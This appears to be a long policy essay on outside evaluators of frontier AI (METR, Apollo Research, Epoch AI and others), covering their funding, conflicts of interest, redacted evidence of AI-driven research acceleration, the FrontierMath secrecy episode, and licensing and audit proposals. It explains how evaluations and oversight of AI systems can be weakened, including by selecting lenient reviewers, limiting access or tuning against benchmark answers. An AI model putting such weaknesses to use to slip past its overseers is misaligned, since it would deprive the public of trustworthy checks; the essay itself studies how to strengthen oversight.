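| Assessor | Says "crossed" when true | Says "crossed" when false | Reader's belief after hearing "crossed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| Less reliable | 60% | 40% | 39% |
| Afraid to offend the company | 60% | 10% | 72% |
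| Quick to see danger | 90% | 60% | 39% |

An assessor who is afraid to offend misses many real crossings but rarely announces one without good reason. People who think METR is too dependent on Anthropic's goodwill should therefore take its bad news more seriously and its reassurances less seriously. People who think METR's staff are quick to see danger, because worry about AI brought them to the job, should do the opposite.

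Some evidence counts against the second suspicion. METR wrote that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research usually gets harder over time and Anthropic's progress depends heavily on computing power. It still reported one, and disclosed that its own team disagreed. But readers have only METR's account of how it weighed the hidden evidence. If METR could publish that evidence, people who distrust its judgement could assess the evidence themselves.

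### How outside readers used the findings

The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the acceleration with public data. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result but came away convinced. His check is better support than another expert's praise for the report, because it doesn't depend on trusting METR. But it can't confirm METR's explanation of the cause, because much of the evidence for that is private.

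The philosopher Toby Ord was more doubtful. He argued that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for the jump, he read the scores as showing progress about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the benchmark scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic hadn't redacted, and not the main reason for its conclusion. METR has said that it took the twofold estimate more seriously because of the redacted evidence, so Shlegeris may well be right. But Ord can't check the redacted evidence for mistakes, so he can only partly assess METR's conclusion.

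Others changed their forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and said he had been seriously wrong. He said the report made superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely to him. METR has hired Greenblatt since his work on the Hugging Face investigation, so he isn't quite an outsider. Shlegeris put the chance that AI companies build superintelligence within the next year at about one in three. These forecasts go well beyond METR's findings. The findings include no published forecast for future models, and they don't establish how far the gains extend beyond tasks that are easy to grade.

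Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* focuses on that last gap. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google shows AI doing far worse at real research work than benchmarks suggest, and that the difference is growing. He complains that Anthropic has not released data of similar detail and quality. METR saw internal records that might help settle whether Anthropic is an exception, but neither Naam nor his opponents can use them.

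The blogger thezvi found the acceleration unsurprising. He would have liked fewer redactions, but preferred a redacted report to none. He also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then read the full 100 pages and ask their own experts about the redacted evidence without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors.

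## 2025 to 2028: who pays, chooses and checks the outside groups

Readers who can't see the evidence used by METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research or SecureBio have to trust these groups, so it matters whom the groups depend on. No public body routinely checks their work, and outsiders learn about their money, staff and contracts mainly from what the groups choose to publish.

### Donors, fees and investors

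METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. METR's *Why donate?* explains that the group relies on a wide range of independent donors to keep its evaluations trustworthy. Its first large grant, about $17 million, came through The Audacious Project, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In late 2025, METR sought about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work. By August 2026, it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

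With that much money, METR could probably pay for much of the computing it now gets free, even though the gifts are large (OpenAI gave roughly $400,000 of credits for the Hugging Face investigation alone). But no amount of donor money can replace access to an unreleased model. So although refusing payment protects METR from the fear of losing income, it can still fear losing access.

By contrast, Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market rate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses work if the payment depends on the result, and it takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't take part in evaluating it.

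Charging fees can free an evaluator from having to raise donations. In December 2024, Apollo Research (2024) was still looking for recurring seven-figure commitments from philanthropists, and its leaders were spending a lot of their time on fundraising. But an evaluator that charges fees can lose future contracts if a client dislikes its report, even if no single payment depends on the findings.

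In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It raised money from venture investors and set up a separate team to sell safety products, starting with tools for monitoring AI coding agents. It wants customers who are at the frontier of developing or using such agents, so a developer it evaluates could also buy its software. Apollo's published conflict-of-interest rules, which date from two months before the change, don't mention product sales.

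Apollo has tried to protect its mission through its board. It reserved one of the three seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. It will reserve a second seat on the same terms once the board grows to six. The first such director is Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024. He can object publicly or resign, but the other two directors can outvote him.

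Redwood and SecureBio are nonprofits that have both received grants from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Anthropic's right to approve SecureBio's current review before publication may matter more than who pays.

### Shareholders and former colleagues

METR's ban on donations from employees of frontier developers doesn't mention investors, who may have much more money at stake.

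In September 2026, Substack author Kevin Bass alleged that METR had an indirect financial tie to Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relayed the claim without checking it. Bass said that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz used his Anthropic shares to help fund Good Ventures Foundation and Coefficient Giving, which supported METR. Forbes had estimated the donated stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth more than $7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, said the shares had not literally gone to his organization.

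METR names neither organisation among its donors, but its list ends with "many others". There is little sign that any such tie has made METR lenient towards Anthropic. In May it called the company's case on automated research inadequate, and in November it said the company had understated its own acceleration. Still, readers shouldn't have to infer a donor's influence from the tone of METR's reports. METR could publish how much each large donor gives and ask large donors to declare any shares in companies it evaluates.

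METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* names two more recent arrivals, Joe Benton from Anthropic and Josh Engels from DeepMind. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that critics have questioned METR's independence because of such connections.

A former employee may go easy on old friends or be unusually hard on an employer they left unhappily. Barnes told Time (*Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*) that she had been among OpenAI's most openly critical employees. The hope of a future job is harder to deal with, because an evaluator who wants to join Anthropic next year has a reason to be polite now. METR disclosed one such conflict in its November report. METR could also require evaluators to wait a year before joining a company they had assessed, though this might put off some of the people it most wants to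 hire.

### How a contract hid OpenAI's role in FrontierMath

Disclosure doesn't work if the contract that creates a conflict of interest also forbids the group to mention it. This happened to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, with a benchmark called FrontierMath.

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a collection of new, unpublished problems that existing models could rarely solve. More than 60 mathematicians helped write them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2%, up from a previous best of 2%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

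In January 2025, a contractor who had worked on the benchmark complained on LessWrong that the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. The post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, also said OpenAI might have the problems and their answers. The mathematicians had signed non-disclosure agreements to keep the problems secret, and most believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder.

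Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was still setting aside as a separate test. Epoch could evaluate any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Epoch had asked for permission before the November announcement and received it only in time for the launch of o3.

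Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said Epoch should have made openness with its contributors a non-negotiable condition. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who was paying, an explanation that Fortune (2025) also reported. But Epoch later acknowledged that it had been free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work, though not which one, and it had told only some of them.

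Besiroglu said OpenAI had promised verbally not to train models on the problems. Even if OpenAI kept that promise, having the answers could have helped it. Suppose a company tests 20 experimental models on 250 problems, and each model can solve such problems 10% of the time on average. Through luck alone, the best of them will probably score about 13% or 14%. If the company announces that score, it will exaggerate the model's ability without having trained on the problems. More usefully, the company could test each change to its training method against the benchmark and keep the changes that helped, which a rival without the answers couldn't do nearly as often.

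There is no evidence that OpenAI inflated o3's score in this way. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was legitimate, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on problems OpenAI hadn't seen. Readers in December couldn't have known that Epoch hadn't done this test.

The episode shows that secrecy can be a problem in outside groups as well as in companies. Epoch's managers knew about the conflict, but the contract barred them from naming the funder, and they began to explain it properly in public only after one of their own contractors complained.

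Epoch now publishes much more. Its list of supporters gives the date and usually the amount of each donation of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. It also lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Epoch has committed to disclosing any research sponsorship or data-access agreement with industry. It also says it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, reasoning that this would give it more money if AI became more important. Those investments give it a financial interest in the industry it measures, and it doesn't say which companies' shares it holds.

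The table compares the published rules of the three groups that give the most detail.

| | METR | Apollo Research | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment from developers | None for risk assessments; accepts free credits | Generally asks for market rates | Charges at least what industry consultants do |
| Other money | Donations, a few from public bodies, and a contract with the European AI Office | Venture investment and some philanthropy | Mostly grants and donations |
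| Financial conflicts | Avoids them where possible and discloses the rest | Excludes staff with a financial interest from the evaluation | Holds AI stocks and says so |
| Disclosure of funders | Names many donors, without amounts | Names its investors, without amounts | Names large donors, mostly with amounts, and clients |

### The company picks its reviewers

All these rules apply after a company has chosen an evaluator. The choice itself can distort the results, even if every evaluator is honest and nobody threatens anyone.

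Suppose five evaluators of varying strictness would report the same serious problem 90%, 80%, 70%, 50% and 30% of the time, an average of 64%. A company works with all five for a year, then renews its agreements with only the two that reported the fewest problems. The average falls to 40%, even though no evaluator has changed how it works, and the company can still truthfully say that independent experts reviewed its model.

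Outside groups can also see which behaviour gets them invited back. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" Nonprofits have a similar worry about access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that companies give access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side". He thought this was partly why testing periods were short and access was limited.

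A company can only go so far in shopping around for a favourable evaluator. A good report from an unknown group won't reassure many people, and dropping METR after a bad review would look bad. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access in October, five months after METR publicly rejected Anthropic's argument about automated research. But a company can make less noticeable changes, such as giving a critical evaluator a narrower question or fewer days. It would help if developers published which groups they approached, what those groups asked to examine, and why any arrangement ended.

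Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for Faculty's work because it considers the work urgent and there is no settled system for funding evaluators. It thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. A pool would separate payment from selection if someone other than the developers decided how to spend it, but not if each company could still direct its share to an evaluator it liked.

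### Too few people

METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so the six working inside Anthropic are more than a tenth of the organisation. Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability centre at the Wharton School, told CNBC that the field is "not robust enough right now".

Money helps evaluators, but they want to hire the same people as developers do. Barnes, posting as elizabethbarnes, explained that companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model. METR therefore needs researchers who could otherwise work at those companies, and has to compete with the companies on pay. This is also why so many evaluators have worked for developers. Excluding all former employees would rule out many of the people who can tell when a company's explanation doesn't make sense.

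METR reported in June 2026 that it had hired researchers from leading PhD programmes. It also made some of its contractors full-time staff (METR, 2026). Training newcomers should gradually make the field less dependent on the companies' former employees, but a new graduate can't immediately replace someone who has run a large training project.

Testing is also getting more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. Some testers said they now get days with a model instead of weeks, and have to use it through a connection that is shared with other testers and has usage limits.

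The shortage gives established groups some bargaining power, because a developer that falls out with METR can't easily find an equally experienced group. The shortage also makes METR's work harder to check.

### Standards, licences and the White House accord

Evaluators have started to write rules for themselves. METR's staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes auditing of frontier developers, has proposed four levels of assurance, from a short audit of one system to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Such scales would let readers immediately distinguish a two-week review from a permanent presence inside a company. Evaluators can use these standards to decide when to refuse a bad contract, but the standards are voluntary, so companies don't have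 to offer better ones.

Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposed in June 2025 that governments license "independent verification organisations" to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Fathom describes this as a marketplace, which suggests that developers would choose and pay a verifier, while the government decided which verifiers could compete. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, thinks government oversight is necessary because verifiers that depend on AI companies for revenue might otherwise "start rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing helps if the authority revokes the licences of verifiers that do this. To identify them, the authority would need to repeat some assessments itself or at least read the unredacted reports.

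California has gone furthest with this idea. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for these organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both bills. The registry makes it easier to find out who is auditing AI companies, but it doesn't give auditors funding or access to developers' systems. Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards licensed verifiers.

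Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, which will prevent developers from ending outside review altogether after a bad report. But if a developer hires its own auditor, it can look for a more lenient one the following year. The state could reduce this problem by appointing the auditor itself or by requiring developers to explain any change of auditor.

Congress might replace some of these state rules before anyone has tried them. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill could override state frontier safety laws, and it also provides for licensed verifiers. Fathom helped draft some of the bill's language, and OpenAI backs the provision on verifiers.

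The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 is currently the closest thing to a national standard. President Trump called the one-page text "morally binding", but it leaves the companies to decide whom to appoint, how to pay them, what to show them and what to publish.

### Bank examiners and air-accident investigators

Amodei's model for embedded evaluators was bank supervisors, while critics of the Hugging Face investigation preferred the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as a model. Both have powers that AI evaluators lack, but they treat the public very differently.

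| | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Power to demand access | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | None | Anthropic, then the public with redactions |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer decides | None | The developer decides |
| Fathom's licensed verifiers | Probably the developer, among licensed groups | Probably the developer | Depends on the rules of the licence | Depends on the rules of the licence |
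| US bank examiners | The regulator | Banks, mostly through compulsory charges | A legal right to examine the bank's records | The bank and regulators, mostly in secret |
| US air-accident investigators | The NTSB | Taxpayers | Subpoenas and control of the evidence | The public |

Banks pay for much of their own supervision, but a bank can't withhold its fee because it dislikes an examiner. This is the best precedent for pooled funding of AI evaluators. Bank supervision is a less attractive model for disclosure, because a bank generally may not publish its examination report, in case news of a weakness starts a run on the bank. METR's right to publish about Anthropic is better for the public than any publication right a bank examiner has, but METR's right of access is much weaker than an examiner's.

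An overseer with legal power may not use it. The Federal Reserve's supervisors had found serious problems at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023, but the Fed's own review concluded that the supervisors hadn't made the bank fix them fast enough.

The NTSB investigates without an invitation and chooses its own questions. It needs the industry's expertise, so it lets airlines and manufacturers supply specialists to help establish the facts. They can comment on the evidence, but the NTSB writes the analysis and decides on the probable cause. METR and Redwood could have divided responsibilities in the same way at OpenAI. They needed the company's engineers to explain its systems, but not to set the dates of the investigation.

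US law forbids the NTSB to release the audio from a cockpit voice recorder, but the agency can publish a transcript of the parts it considers relevant. OpenAI, by contrast, limited how many excerpts from its agents' reasoning the public could read. An AI investigator with the NTSB's powers could keep real trade secrets out of a report without letting the company decide what to leave out.

The NTSB can't order an airline to change anything, but the Federal Aviation Administration, the aviation regulator, has to respond to its recommendations. An AI investigation board would need a regulator to do the same, and the United States has no federal agency with that job for frontier models. Assessing risk also differs from investigating a crash, because METR has to judge whether something that hasn't happened is likely to happen, with no wreckage to examine.

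### Costs and risks of compulsory review

A national system would be expensive, and a rule written for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars could cripple a small developer. Lawmakers can limit the burden by applying the rules only to the most capable models. Qualified staff are harder to find than money. If several states require different audits in the same year, developers may hire firms that can check paperwork but can't investigate a model.

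Every additional reviewer is another potential source of leaks, and METR's security incidents in the spring of 2026 show that even a careful group can make mistakes. Licensing could require evaluators to have good security before they receive anything sensitive, though expensive requirements would favour large firms over small nonprofits.

Companies may also come to control the system that is supposed to check them. They will employ most of the experts when officials write the detailed criteria. Officials who rely on the companies' advice, and may later work for them, could set tests the companies already expect to pass. The companies' support for California's laws and, in Congress, for licensed verifiers could still be sincere, since they have reason to prefer one clear set of rules to many.

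In 2024, Time reported Barnes' concern that governments were planning to rely on safety tests that didn't yet exist. The tests have improved, but models have kept becoming too capable for them to measure, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with most of Anthropic's tests of automated research. If a law had required developers to pass those tests, auditors would soon have learned very little from checking the results.

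This is a good reason to keep specific tests and pass marks out of legislation for now. It is a much weaker reason to delay rules about who chooses an evaluator, which records the evaluator can demand, and whether a contract may hide who is paying. A rule against hiding the funder doesn't require a mature science of AI evaluation, and it would have helped Epoch's mathematicians in 2024, who should have been told that OpenAI was paying.
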